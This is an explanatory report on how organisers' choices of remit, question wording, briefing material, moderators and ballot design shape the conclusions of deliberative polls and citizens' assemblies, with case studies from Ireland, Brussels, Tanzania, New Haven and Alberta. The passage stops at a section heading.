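# How briefings, moderators, question wording and AI mediators shape what deliberating groups conclude

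## What happens in a deliberation, and who controls each step?

Public deliberation brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, to learn about a policy question, discuss it and reach a considered view. Its two main formats are the deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, then ask them the same questions again. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by stratified lottery (one that matches the population on traits such as age and sex) hears evidence, deliberates over several sessions and writes recommendations. James Fishkin of Stanford University devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?*, organisers have since run more than 150 of these polls in over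 50 countries and jurisdictions.

In both formats, someone picks the question, the reading material, the speakers, the discussion leaders and the person who drafts the result. Through each of these choices, organisers can change what the group concludes, whether or not they mean to.

### One assembly, from remit to vote

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 left unusually full records, so an outsider can follow each step of its work on abortion. At the time, Article 40.3.3 of the Irish constitution, inserted by the Eighth Amendment in 1983, protected the right to life of the unborn.

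The first way to shape a deliberation is through the remit, meaning the question a group formally receives and the limits on its answer. In this case the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set the remit. According to the preamble of the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1*, the Oireachtas asked members to consider the Eighth Amendment and make such recommendations as they saw fit. This remit was loose. If parliament had asked only about pregnancies after rape, most of what the assembly eventually recommended would have fallen outside it. The one limit was that members could recommend a change to the constitution, but drafting the new clause was not their job.

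A polling company then recruited 99 citizens to match the population on sex, age, geography and social class, as the Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy* recounts, and they sat under an independent chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. Most organisers use a two-stage lottery. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, part of a practical guide to running assemblies, reports that the first stage often involves 10,000 to 30,000 random invitations; the second draws a representative group from those who accept. The project team, made up of officials from the commissioning authority and staff of the operator (the outside body that runs the event), sets the selection criteria. A group can match the census on age and sex and still lean one way on the topic if people on one side accept more readily, so some organisers also stratify by attitude. The invitation itself can affect who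 is interested in attending. Gastil's *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (2018) describes a survey experiment in which a payment and the presence of a member of Congress did most to raise interest, though the politician did not attract people who distrusted government.

Next, someone has to decide what members read and whom they hear. DemocracyNext's *The Governance of a Citizens' Assembly* describes a model in which a content group of four to eight people with different views on the issue decides both, and an oversight group approves the information kit and the list of speakers one to two months ahead. Some organisers add a balance review, in which people with opposing views check the material. The content group controls which facts and options members have in mind when they start to talk, and a consideration it leaves out may never come up. Members have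 some power at this step, because they write the questions that experts answer, and in Ireland they asked for some of the documents in their packs. But the organisers generally decide who sits on the panel.

The Irish organisers put a moderator at every small-group table and gave all the tables the same conversation starters. Who speaks next, when to leave a topic and which remark to follow up still depend on the moderator, and few outsiders can check those choices in a private session.

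Control is more complicated at the drafting step. Members suggested issues for the ballot papers in March 2017, and Laffoy and her staff then wrote the drafts with help from an expert advisory group and a steering group of members. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2017), members accepted the first two ballots unchanged over the weekend of 22 April and revised the later ones. The last draft listed eight grounds on which abortion might be lawful, and The Journal reported that members voted to expand the list to 13. An earlier Irish body, the Convention on the Constitution, gave its members less opportunity to revise the ballot. Its support team drafted the ballot on the Saturday night, and members discussed it on Sunday morning. The Citizens' Assembly acknowledged in an information note that the short time for revisions limited how far the chair could respond to suggestions.

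The members voted in secret:

| Ballot | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not retain Article 40.3.3 in full, or retain it | 79–12 |
| 2 | Replace or amend it, or repeal it outright | 50–39 |
| 3 | Authorise parliament to legislate, or settle the matter in the constitution | 51–38 |

Voting rules also affect what an assembly concludes. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for a recommendation at 75 to 80 percent support. Only the first Irish result meets it, so under that rule the assembly would have rejected the existing clause without recommending a replacement. The order of the ballots and who could vote on each also mattered. The 12 members who wanted to keep the clause could still vote on how to change it. Only two members declined to choose on ballot 2, so at least ten of the 12 took a side, and the margin was 11. The ballot was secret, so nobody knows which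 side they took, but excluding them might have reversed the result.

### Separate outputs, separate outcomes

At the end of a deliberative poll, each participant fills in the questionnaire alone, and the output is a set of percentages from before and after the deliberation. At a 2011 poll on Korean unification, for instance, the share of participants who thought South Korea should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 percent. Because there is no joint text, nobody can slant the conclusion by drafting it. But researchers write the questions before the event, so they may miss what the groups actually talked about. In a citizens' assembly, the members usually write the recommendations themselves and vote on them. The Irish assembly was somewhere between the two, with members voting individually and in secret on options that staff had drafted and members could amend.

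Any of these exercises can affect what individuals believe afterwards, what the group's text says, and how members feel about the process. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a member can accept a vague statement without changing her mind, and the 38 members who lost the third Irish ballot presumably went home with the views they had voted for. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first two outcomes in studying the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements from people's private opinions. It reports how strongly participants endorsed the statements separately from how divided the groups remained.

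Satisfaction is the weakest guide of the three. Participants nearly always report high satisfaction, but organisers seldom publish their failures, and people can be content with a process that had obvious faults. At one European deliberative poll in Gastil's review, 45 percent of participants said a few people had dominated the discussions, and 68 percent said there was too little time. In a classroom experiment, students judged a decision legitimate when they felt they had influenced it, and voting gave them that feeling as well as discussion did. A high satisfaction score may therefore mean only that members felt heard.

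### Why organisers claim authority for considered opinion

Most people have little reason to study most policy questions, so an ordinary poll often records a reaction to a headline. Supporters of deliberation say that participants give better answers because they have learned about the issue and met people who disagree with them. The Deliberative Democracy Lab goes further and says that the changes in opinion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the chance to be more informed and engaged.

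A group's conclusion shows what an informed public would think only if its members changed their views because of things any member of the public would also have encountered, such as the facts and the opposing arguments. If they changed their views because of one moderator's manner or the order of one ballot, a second group drawn from the same population could reach a different conclusion, and neither group would speak for an informed public. The problem is worse when the organiser has a stake in the answer. When an official chooses the briefing and later cites the assembly as the voice of the people, the conclusion he cites partly reflects his own choice of briefing.

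Some critics would deny deliberating groups decision-making power even if the process had no such faults. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that giving these groups a formal say in decisions would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. She points out that the wider public may have to accept or reject a recommendation without knowing anything about the discussion or the reasons behind it. Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling Up*, found that citizens saw a decision as fairer when a deliberating group had taken part, but mostly when the authorities followed the group's advice.

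### Finding out which lever caused a change

If support for a policy rises 20 points between the first survey and the last, the rise could come from the briefing, the experts, the moderators or the other participants. It could also come from events in the news, or from participants reading up because they knew a discussion was coming. A before-and-after survey measures only the combined effect of all these, and the published tables for many deliberative polls report only this comparison.

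A control group removes part of the problem. Researchers survey similar people who do not take part, at the same two times, and subtract their change from the participants' change. If participants moved 20 points and the controls moved 5, the exercise accounts for 15. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* describes how America in One Room used this method when it brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of 26 proposals that had sharply split the parties, and the movement was statistically significant on 19 of those 22, according to Stanford News (2021). The control group also matters here because the researchers chose the 26 proposals for their wide gaps, and some wide gaps shrink on a second measurement by chance alone. But this kind of control group tests the weekend as a whole, so it cannot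 separate the effect of a good briefing from that of a persuasive moderator.

To separate the levers, researchers have to vary them one at a time and assign people or groups to the versions at random. Gastil's review contains several examples:

- **Reading against discussion.** Carman and colleagues (2015) put 961 people into 76 discussion groups on evidence-based medicine and gave another 377 the reading material alone. Correct answers on a knowledge test rose 8 percent among the readers and 17 percent in the most intensive format, a three-day panel. Reading by itself thus accounts for roughly half of the panel's gain. The other half still mixes discussion with three days of access to seven experts.
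- **Preparation against the event.** Farrar and colleagues (2010) ran a deliberative poll in Connecticut as a randomised experiment, so that they could separate the effect of the day itself from what people did in anticipation of it. On a little-known question about revenue sharing, views shifted at both points. On a hotly debated airport expansion they moved much less.
- **Moderators.** Humphreys and colleagues (2006) used a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, where more than 3,500 citizens met in groups under randomly assigned leaders. Groups tended to end up with the positions their leaders held.
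- **The form of the output.** Grönlund and colleagues (2010) had half of 12 Finnish groups finish with a secret ballot and the other half with a joint statement. The groups that wrote a statement gained more knowledge and more trust in other people.

The Finnish result is suggestive at best. People in the same group affect one another, so the experiment has closer to 12 independent observations than to one per participant. Deliberative polls already do part of the randomisation needed, because organisers assign participants to small groups at random, according to a Stanford flyer. If the groups then diverge by more than chance would explain, something in the rooms caused it. But if each moderator leads only one group, nobody can separate the moderator's effect from the effect of that group's particular mix of people. Having each moderator lead several groups would solve this.

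Such trials are rare because they are expensive. Testing two versions each of the question, briefing, moderator and drafter produces 16 combinations. With ten groups of 12 people for each combination, a trial would need 1,920 participants, about twice as many as took part in the discussion groups in Carman's trial. Most researchers vary only one or two of these factors and hold the rest fixed, so their results may not apply to a deliberation where the others differ.

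### Telling influence from steering

Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so a change of opinion does not prove wrongdoing. Steering is a shift in a particular direction caused by the process rather than by the members' own reasons, and it can be unintentional.

Influence on a deliberating group is acceptable when it works through reasons and facts that members could contest, and when the group would reach about the same conclusion with a different but equally competent moderator, briefing or drafter. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* already covers the first condition. Under its criteria, organisers disclose who chose the evidence and on what basis, members can request more and have the final say over the wording, and dissenters can add a minority report. The second comes from the experiments, and can be tested by changing one of these and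 comparing the groups' conclusions. The influence of the leaders in São Tomé clearly fails this second condition.

The second Irish ballot is a harder case. Before the vote, Laffoy (2017), in *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 2*, told members that nobody could say for certain what outright repeal would lead to. She relied on a paper by the barrister Brian Murray, which set out three possible legal consequences and judged the likeliest to be that abortion law would become a matter for parliament alone. According to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*, some members said afterwards that they had voted against repeal because of this advice, and one of them was unsure that it was correct. Laffoy refused to run the ballot again. The first half of the test comes out mostly in her favour. Members had Murray's paper in their packs, they could question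 three lawyers before voting, and she told them that either option could lead to looser or stricter law. Yet her script called the implications of repeal uncertain and did not use that word for the alternative, a replacement clause that nobody had written yet. Six members switching sides would have changed the result, and no one tested whether a differently balanced explanation would have had that effect, so the influence looks acceptable but leaves some doubt.

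People who accept the test's aim can still disagree over its weak points. The swap works only if someone can recognise an equally good substitute. If two careful briefings lead groups to different conclusions, neither is obviously the neutral one, and Gastil notes that there is no morally neutral standpoint for judging the decisions themselves.

Opinion change based on trust is also hard to classify. Baccaro and colleagues (2016) ran discussions in Geneva on the political rights of foreigners and found that opinions changed most among people who had not stated a position beforehand. The views other group members already held explained this shift better than the arguments anyone made. A person who learns that most of a varied group disagrees with her has some reason to think again, even if nobody offers an argument, though a strict reader would call this conformity, and so steering. Few of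 the Irish members could have checked a barrister's reading of the constitution, so most had to trust it.

The hardest dispute is over reasons that the organisers supplied. Members of a group given a one-sided briefing can explain their vote sincerely and in detail, using only the facts they received. They were free to challenge the material, but they could hardly ask about omissions they did not know about. Interviewing them would not reveal the problem, but running a second group with a different briefing might.

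## Does the wording of the question limit the answer?

Organisers can narrow a discussion before they choose the facts for a briefing, when they write the question. They make three choices then, which people often treat as one. The wording describes the issue, the remit sets what members may answer, and the option list sets what they may vote on at the end. An organiser who introduces pensions as a problem of rising costs has chosen a wording. If she then asks how to make pensions affordable, she has set a remit, and a member who thinks pensions are too low will struggle to make that case within it. If the final vote offers four reforms and no way to keep the present system, she has limited the option list as well.

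Members can read a narrow remit and object to it on the first day. A short option list becomes obvious only at the vote, when there is little time to change it. Wording is harder to notice because members adopt the organiser's terms as soon as they start talking.

### Does discussion cancel out the wording?

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes people's answers. For example, people give more tolerant answers when an issue is described as a matter of free speech than when it is described as a matter of public order.

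In 2003 the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether conversation removes framing effects. Some participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform in the United States as a question of free speech, and others read one about the power of special interests. Some then gave their opinions without discussing the issue. Others discussed it first, either with people who had all read the same article or in a group that mixed readers of the two. The mixed conversations eliminated the framing effect, but conversations among people who had read the same article did not. They also found that framing effects tended to be short-lived.

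Richards, Morrell and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Phenomena in Democratic Deliberation*, also conclude from this experiment and a later one by Druckman that discussion can neutralise a frame, but not if every participant saw the same one. They add that people who have seen different frames are more likely to express views that cut across the usual sides.

This is a problem for assemblies, because all the members receive the same remit, hear the same opening speech and read the same booklet. Randomly assigning members to tables does not expose them to different frames, so a whole assembly resembles the groups in which everyone had read one article. Framing effects are short-lived, but that is little reassurance, because members vote at the end of the process, when the organisers may have repeated the frame at every session.

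The comparison has limits, because assembly members spend days on an issue and bring ways of seeing it from their jobs, families and newspapers. Researchers also disagree about what happens when frames compete. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, cites a review that left open whether competing frames cancel out, push people back towards the values they already held, or make them think harder. He also concedes that the evidence on the size of framing effects is very uncertain.

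A frame can influence participants without fooling them. Druckman (2001) reviewed the ways framing supposedly shows citizens to be incompetent, and found some isolated cases but more evidence that people use frames in a reasoned way. Someone who reads about free speech and then gives it more weight may have realised that it matters. This makes framing hard to classify under the test for steering. The influence passes the first half of the test because the reader has a reason that she could defend and others could contest, but it fails the second because the group might have reached a different conclusion if an equally careful organiser had written about special interests.

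### Balanced arguments inside one frame

Barisione argues that organisers can give equal space to the arguments for and against every policy and still decide how the issue is framed. He uses "frame" to mean the answers to prior questions, such as what the issue is about, what is at stake and which alternatives exist. Members who accept those answers will judge each argument by them, often without noticing, and the organisers may not notice either. Adding another argument against the policy does not help much if it rests on the same answers, so members need what he calls a counterframe, a different account of what the issue is.

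Discussion can supply counterframes when members arrive with different ones, but is less likely to when they all share a frame, whether from the organisers or from the society they live in. Building on this point and on earlier work by Calvert and Warren, Blue and Dale (2016) argue in *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change* that fair procedures during discussion are not enough, and that organisers should make several frames available from the start. *Deliberative Mini-publics as a Partial Antidote to Authoritarian Information Strategies* gives one reason to supply frames, proposing that deliberating groups can partly counter the manipulative frames of authoritarian governments by using frames that treat people as free and equal citizens. However, organisers can also introduce bias through the frames they supply.

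Barisione's own case is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels for two days in 2007. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 percent, the largest shift on any question in the survey. Participants also learned something, as correct answers to nine factual questions rose from 39 to 55 percent.

The briefing on pensions described the main pension systems and set out four approaches, with arguments for and against each. But it opened by explaining that Europe was ageing and that fewer workers would have to pay for pensions and pensioners' healthcare. Its column of facts covered only the shrinking workforce and the ageing population. Only the last four of the 18 arguments raised matters such as fairness to people who had worked hard for a pension, or workers whose jobs are too physically demanding to continue. Barisione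 concludes that participants were weighing solutions to a financial problem, and that a reader would come away thinking later retirement was unavoidable.

The option list had its own effect. The briefing grouped higher birth rates, immigration and movement within the EU under one heading, "demographic solutions". If these had been three separate approaches, raising the retirement age would have been one of six. Barisione also objects that the think tank behind the event, Notre Europe, consulted members from only four of the eight political groups in the European Parliament, and that all four held positions acceptable to the European Commission. This is less convincing, because the groups left out included the mainstream centre-right European People's Party.

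Barisione does not claim to have shown that the frame caused the 24-point fall, and says that separating its effect from the force of the better argument would take an experiment, such as giving different groups differently worded briefings. People who learned about Europe's age structure may well have changed their minds for good reasons. But the organisers announced afterwards that EU citizens "accept the need for pension reform", a need the briefing had taken for granted.

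### Three official remits

Governments and parliaments usually set remits after they have already decided something. The table compares three of them.

| Assembly | What members had to answer | What this excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | How the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 | Whether to reach net zero, and whether to do it sooner |
| French Citizens' Convention on Climate, 2019–2020 | How to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice | A weaker target, and measures that members considered unfair |
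| Irish Citizens' Assembly on the Eighth Amendment, 2016–2017 | What to recommend about the clause | Drafting the replacement |

The British members had the least power to change their remit. Parliament had made the 2050 target law in 2019, and six committees of the House of Commons then commissioned the assembly to advise on how to meet it. Members could add recommendations towards the end, but the date stayed fixed. The protest group Extinction Rebellion had campaigned for a citizens' assembly and for net zero by 2025, so the remit excluded the question that mattered most to its supporters. It was reasonable for an elected parliament that had already settled the target to ask for help with the means. But the assembly's support for particular policies can't be cited as evidence that an informed public would choose the 2050 target, because nobody asked the members about it.

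In France, the prime minister fixed the goal and left the means fairly open. His letter to the convention listed subjects such as housing, transport and farming, and invited members to consider any other measure they thought relevant. They used this freedom to include changes to the constitution and a new crime of ecocide among their 149 proposals, though neither would do much for emissions by 2030. The effect of the fairness condition is harder to assess. Members did not propose a higher carbon tax, perhaps because of this condition, or perhaps because they remembered that a planned rise in fuel tax had set off the yellow vest protests that led to the convention. President Macron then rejected three proposals, including a tax on dividends, so some limits on the convention's answer came after it had finished.

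The Irish parliament gave its assembly several topics in the same resolution but worded them very differently. On abortion it only named the Eighth Amendment, so members could express almost any view. On climate it asked "how the State can make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change", which gave a member who doubted that Ireland should be a leader no obvious place to say so.

On abortion, the narrowing came later, through the three ballots. The second was on whether to replace the clause or repeal it, so members who wanted a strict new clause voted the same way as those who wanted a clause that handed the matter to parliament. On the third ballot, 51 members chose to leave the matter to parliament, but only 39 had voted for repeal on the second. At least 12 of the 51 had therefore not voted for repeal, although according to Brian Murray's advice, repeal would probably have left the law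 to parliament too.

If the staff had reversed the order and first asked whether parliament or the constitution should settle the matter, the choice between repeal and a new clause would have looked more like a question of legal drafting. Some of those 12 might then have voted differently. But members could amend the drafts, and the order probably had little effect on the law. In 2018 the government asked voters to approve a clause allowing parliament to legislate, and about two thirds did.

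### Can members get past the limits?

Blue and Dale describe a panel in Edmonton, Canada. Dale helped design and run it, so this is an insider's account. In 2012 the city brought together 56 randomly recruited residents for six one-day sessions on energy and climate. The council had already adopted the goal of becoming carbon neutral, and consultants had modelled a low-carbon future for the city. The council wanted to know how far residents would support that future, and gave the panel a discussion paper with proposed actions.

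The organisers agreed that members could go beyond the paper's actions, and they wrote a second background document to widen the discussion. But that document also treated climate change as a matter of energy and emissions, and left little room for other views of the issue, such as how to adapt to it or who would suffer most. In a survey afterwards, one table moderator recalled that members wanted more than one side of the story, and that some suspected the city of promoting an agenda. Another thought members would have spent less time criticising the paper if the organisers had admitted at the start that it took a position.

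The members changed the answer somewhat. Their scenario for going faster and further than the city's plan won some support, and they attached conditions, for instance that the city weigh the costs and benefits of each action and make its decisions in public. Still, 92 percent backed becoming a low-carbon city by 2050, and 94 percent backed the goals and actions in the discussion paper. The members could adjust the speed and terms of the city's plan much more easily than they could replace it with another view of the problem.

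Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, argues that organisers produce such tidy results through agenda setting, framing, the grouping of ideas, voting and a tight schedule. The Edmonton figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Residents might still have backed a low-carbon city after reading three rival papers. One moderator thought more papers would have reassured many panellists, but warned that some already found the reading intimidating.

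### If the question is left open

Organisers can reply that an open remit produces recommendations nobody can act on, and Blue and Dale's second case gives this some support. In February 2014 they ran a one-day panel on water and climate change in southern Alberta with 33 people. The sponsor, the Oldman Watershed Council, is a community body that advises the provincial government, and it gave them very little guidance on what it wanted.

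A week beforehand, members received a document that presented three views of climate change: a problem that people can solve by cutting emissions, an issue of justice, and a force of nature beyond human control. On the day, members stood in the part of the room that matched their view. Almost two thirds chose the solvable problem, only two people chose the force of nature, and the rest chose justice. But justice became the overarching theme of the discussions that followed.

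Blue and Dale attribute this partly to the document and the warm-up exercise, and conclude that the frames influenced what members said. The evidence is thin because there was no comparison group and the organisers had recruited through the council's own networks. Dale, the lead moderator, also sorted members' concerns into themes with the table moderators' help, and one theme was "social justice and responsibility". Members approved her list, but a different moderator might have written a different one. At least one attempt to set the agenda failed. The document and a speaker both stressed the danger of long droughts, but members did not treat drought as a main concern, perhaps because the province had flooded the previous summer.

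The council's director had asked for practical steps that her organisation could take. The suggestions she got included more regulation, better education about extreme weather, incentives to save water and "living within means". Blue and Dale accept that this did not meet the sponsor's needs. In Edmonton, by contrast, the recommendations went into a strategy that the city council adopted unanimously in 2015.

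However, the two panels differed in much more than how open their questions were. The Edmonton panel had six days and a pending policy to advise on, while the water panel had one day, table moderators with three hours of training, and no pending decision to influence. The Irish abortion case also counts against the organisers' reply. Its remit was about as open as a remit can be, yet the assembly produced recommendations that parliament could use, because the chair and her staff turned the discussion into specific ballots. An open question can therefore lead to a specific answer, but somebody has to narrow the question later, and that person gains the power that the author of the remit gave up.

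Barisione suggests that organisers first consult parties, unions, academics and civic groups to identify the main frames, or ways people might think about the topic. There may be only two or three, and each would get a place in the briefing and among the speakers. Independent analysts could also prompt members to consider other frames early on. This would probably have improved the pensions briefing in Brussels, where a trade union might have described later retirement as a loss. Someone must still decide which frames count as the main ones, and a lottery does not solve that, because a random sample of people may all have heard the issue described in the same way.

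## How much do briefings and experts change minds?

After settling the question, organisers decide what members will read and whom they will hear. In a deliberative poll, the reading, the expert sessions and the discussion all take place between the same two surveys, so comparing the surveys can't show which of the three changed people's minds.

If reading the briefing causes most of the change in participants' opinions, whoever writes it has a lot of power over the result, even before discussion begins. If reading has little effect, the choice of experts and the discussions at the tables matter more. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by surveying participants at several points, giving some people the information without the event, and varying the order of the sessions. Their findings seem to conflict.

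### Changes before the discussion starts

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental dispute. A citizens' jury is a small group that hears evidence on one question and then discusses it. Jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute this to "deliberation within", the private weighing of arguments while reading or listening. If they are right, good material and time to think do more than good conversation to produce considered opinions.

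This was one jury with no control group, and the information came first. People who have never thought hard about a topic may change their minds the first time they seriously engage with it, in any form, so whichever phase comes first may appear to cause the change.

EuroPolis, a three-day deliberative poll on immigration and climate change held near Brussels in 2009, had a control group and more surveys. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared 348 participants from across the EU with 729 people who stayed at home. Participants answered the questions four times, but the controls answered only in April and August. The table gives average scores on scales from 0 to 10.

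| Measure | April | On arrival, May | End of event | August | Controls, April to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 to 5.10 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 to 5.61 |
| Fight climate change even at a cost to the economy | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 to 5.80 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 to 7.62 |

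On all four measures, more than half of the change between April and the end of the event happened before participants arrived. They had received the briefing in advance and knew they would have to discuss it. But Europe was in an election campaign, and Sanders had no control interviews from May, so he could not subtract the campaign's effect. The controls, who received no briefing, moved by a quarter of a point on fighting climate change, which suggests that part of the shift had nothing to do with the poll.

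Sanders then tested five explanations for the changes: the kind of person who agrees to attend, gains in knowledge, the quality of the discussions, pressure to conform, and the arguments of experts, politicians and other participants. None satisfied him, though he had to rely partly on participants' own reports of how useful they had found the briefing, the experts and the politicians. Participants also warmed to the EU, although it was not one of the two topics. Their sense of being European rose from 7.11 to 7.53, while the controls' barely moved. Sanders suggests that a few days in friendly company with people from other countries might explain this. If so, some of the change came from the trip and would have happened with any booklet. The poll on pensions in Brussels two years earlier produced no such warming, so the effect may depend on the topic.

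The EuroPolis result casts doubt on the assumption that better arguments explain the shifts. In *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, Anicker (2023) uses the same event to argue that researchers too often explain how deliberative procedures work by appealing to the ideals that justify them, and should instead study the procedures as a technology for shaping opinion.

### The Tanzanian gas experiment

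The cleanest attempt to separate the effects of information from those of deliberation took place in Tanzania, where offshore gas worth roughly fifteen times the country's GDP had been discovered in 2010. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020), Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban blocks. In a random half of these places, 702 people watched a thirty-minute video on the gas and the arguments for and against different policies. The researchers invited a random 401 of them to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came. They sat in 25 groups of about 15, alternating between small-group discussion and questions to experts. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned everyone in the original sample and reached 93 percent.

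The researchers combined the answers into six indices, which they had registered before the event. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each invited group moved relative to people in places where nobody saw the video.

| Index | Video only | Video and event |
|---|---|---|
| Sell gas abroad, with less cheap fuel at home | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Save the revenue and spend less now | +0.01 | −0.04 |
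| Pay revenue out to households as cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Spend on social services before infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Transparency and outside oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | +0.13 | +0.33 |

An effect of 0.27 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the original range of opinion to about the 61st percentile. (The paper's text gives about 0.3 for social services, but its table of results gives 0.13.) The evidence is solid for the effects on exports and cash payments but weak for transparency. People learned from the video alone, but it didn't change their opinions on any of the five policy questions.

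Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation drove the changes and information alone did not. Their design can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the experts, because the event included several rounds of questions to nationally known experts. The people who deliberated therefore received far more information than the people who watched the video, and could ask about what they didn't understand. A fair test of discussion would need a third group who questioned the same experts for two days without meeting in small groups. The experiment had no such group, so the experts may account for most of the change or very little of it.

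The directions in which opinions moved don't show how much experts influenced participants either. Economists in Dar es Salaam told the researchers that Tanzania would gain from exporting gas, and participants moved towards exports. But the International Monetary Fund commonly recommends saving the revenue, and after two days of discussion participants were as keen to spend it as before. They evidently did not adopt everything orthodox economists recommended.

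Participants could also have moved towards one another's opinions. The researchers assigned people to tables at random, so by chance some tables started out keener on exports than others. If people drift towards the local majority, members of those tables would end up keener. The researchers found no sign of this, or of a drift towards the opinions of the men, the richer members or the better educated. But the estimates are noisy. The standard error on the effect of the table's average opinion is about 0.2, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a quarter of a point for each one-point difference in that average.

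The finding on moderators is much firmer. A one-point difference in a moderator's opinion before the event went with a difference of 0.02 in participants' opinions after it, and the data rule out anything much above 0.07. The tables also diverged no more than chance would produce. In São Tomé and Príncipe, by contrast, groups' conclusions had tended to match their leaders' opinions. The Tanzanian moderators had instructions to stay mostly passive and keep their opinions to themselves, the tables did not have to agree on anything, and participants gave their final answers individually. Any of these could explain the difference. Moderators and independent note-takers also summarised the discussions. The paper reports that moderators' opinions did not affect these summaries, but one of the two estimates is significantly negative, which would mean the summaries leaned slightly away from the moderator's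 opinion.

The effects were much the same for people with little general knowledge as for those with a lot, and broadly similar for rich and poor, although the event turned poorer participants against cash payments more than it did richer ones. Many Tanzanian policymakers had doubted that poor farmers could handle the topic. Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, is one of the paper's four authors, so a replication by people with no stake in the method would be useful. The authors registered the outcomes in advance, which limits how far their hopes could influence the analysis.

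### Talking compared with thinking alone

The New Haven, Connecticut, experiment mentioned in the report's first section held the briefing constant in a different way. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, researchers interviewed 1,032 residents in 2002, and 133 came to a weekend on whether to expand the airport and whether to share property tax revenue between towns. Everyone had the same balanced booklet on both issues. According to *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, half the groups discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed the airport first, and everyone filled in a questionnaire after the first session.

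At that point, the airport groups had read about revenue sharing, agreed to come and chatted with other participants, but their opinion on it had not changed. The groups that had discussed it had shifted dramatically. This comparison is stronger than one with people who stayed at home, because both halves were willing to give up a weekend. Gastil's review describes some movement on revenue sharing before the event, but in both accounts the sessions had a substantial effect. As in the Tanzanian event, the sessions combined small-group talk with questions to experts and advocates, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

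The airport sessions had a smaller effect. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year, but only seven that mentioned revenue sharing. Residents had already heard most of the arguments about the airport, so a briefing or an expert had less to add. Briefings are therefore likely to have the most influence on the obscure, technical questions that officials like to give to citizens' panels.

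Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, came closer to isolating conversation. In 2017 they recruited constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for a study of immigration reform. The senators never joined in, but participants knew that they would receive a report. There were 402 people in three conditions:

- In the public condition, 198 people joined moderated text chats in 39 groups of two to nine. They watched short videos, weighed three approaches to immigration and discussed the trade-offs for up to an hour.
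- In the individual condition, 102 people worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made it hard to rush.
- In the control condition, 102 people had access to all the same material but could skip it.

Across 41 survey questions, thinking alone raised scores by 3.3 percentage points over the controls, and discussion raised them by 5.8. People in discussions also scored higher on satisfaction with the session (10 points against 4) and on whether they felt they had changed their minds (9 against 5). On a factual quiz, people who worked alone gained slightly more (7 points against 4), although the difference could be chance.

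This experiment can't show which way anyone moved, because the researchers asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of comparing their positions on immigration before and after. People can enjoy a conversation and feel changed by it while holding the same view. Attending a scheduled chat also takes more commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so the people who completed the public condition may have differed from the start. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the groups to match on measured traits, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured ones. They acknowledge that the effects are small and that the costs of organising a discussion may exceed its benefits.

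### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as "information". In Tanzania it meant half an hour of video, and the experts were part of the deliberation. In Australia the experts probably counted as information, because a citizens' jury normally hears its witnesses in the information phase. If questioning an expert is what changes minds, that would explain both results. It would also fit New Haven, where a booklet alone had little effect and a session that included a panel had a large one. This explanation remains a guess until someone tests expert panels and small groups separately.

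The studies also measured different things. Goodin and Niemeyer tracked attitudes, Sandefur and colleagues tracked policy positions, and Minozzi and colleagues mostly recorded how people felt about the experience. The two studies that tested the knowledge of people who received the information without the discussion both found that they learned facts from it. These studies give little reason to expect that facts alone will change people's positions.

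Results also depend on when people are surveyed. Sandefur and colleagues phoned people weeks afterwards, when passing enthusiasm had probably faded. In EuroPolis, three of the four scores fell back somewhat between the end of the event and August.

### How a briefing can tilt a result without a false sentence

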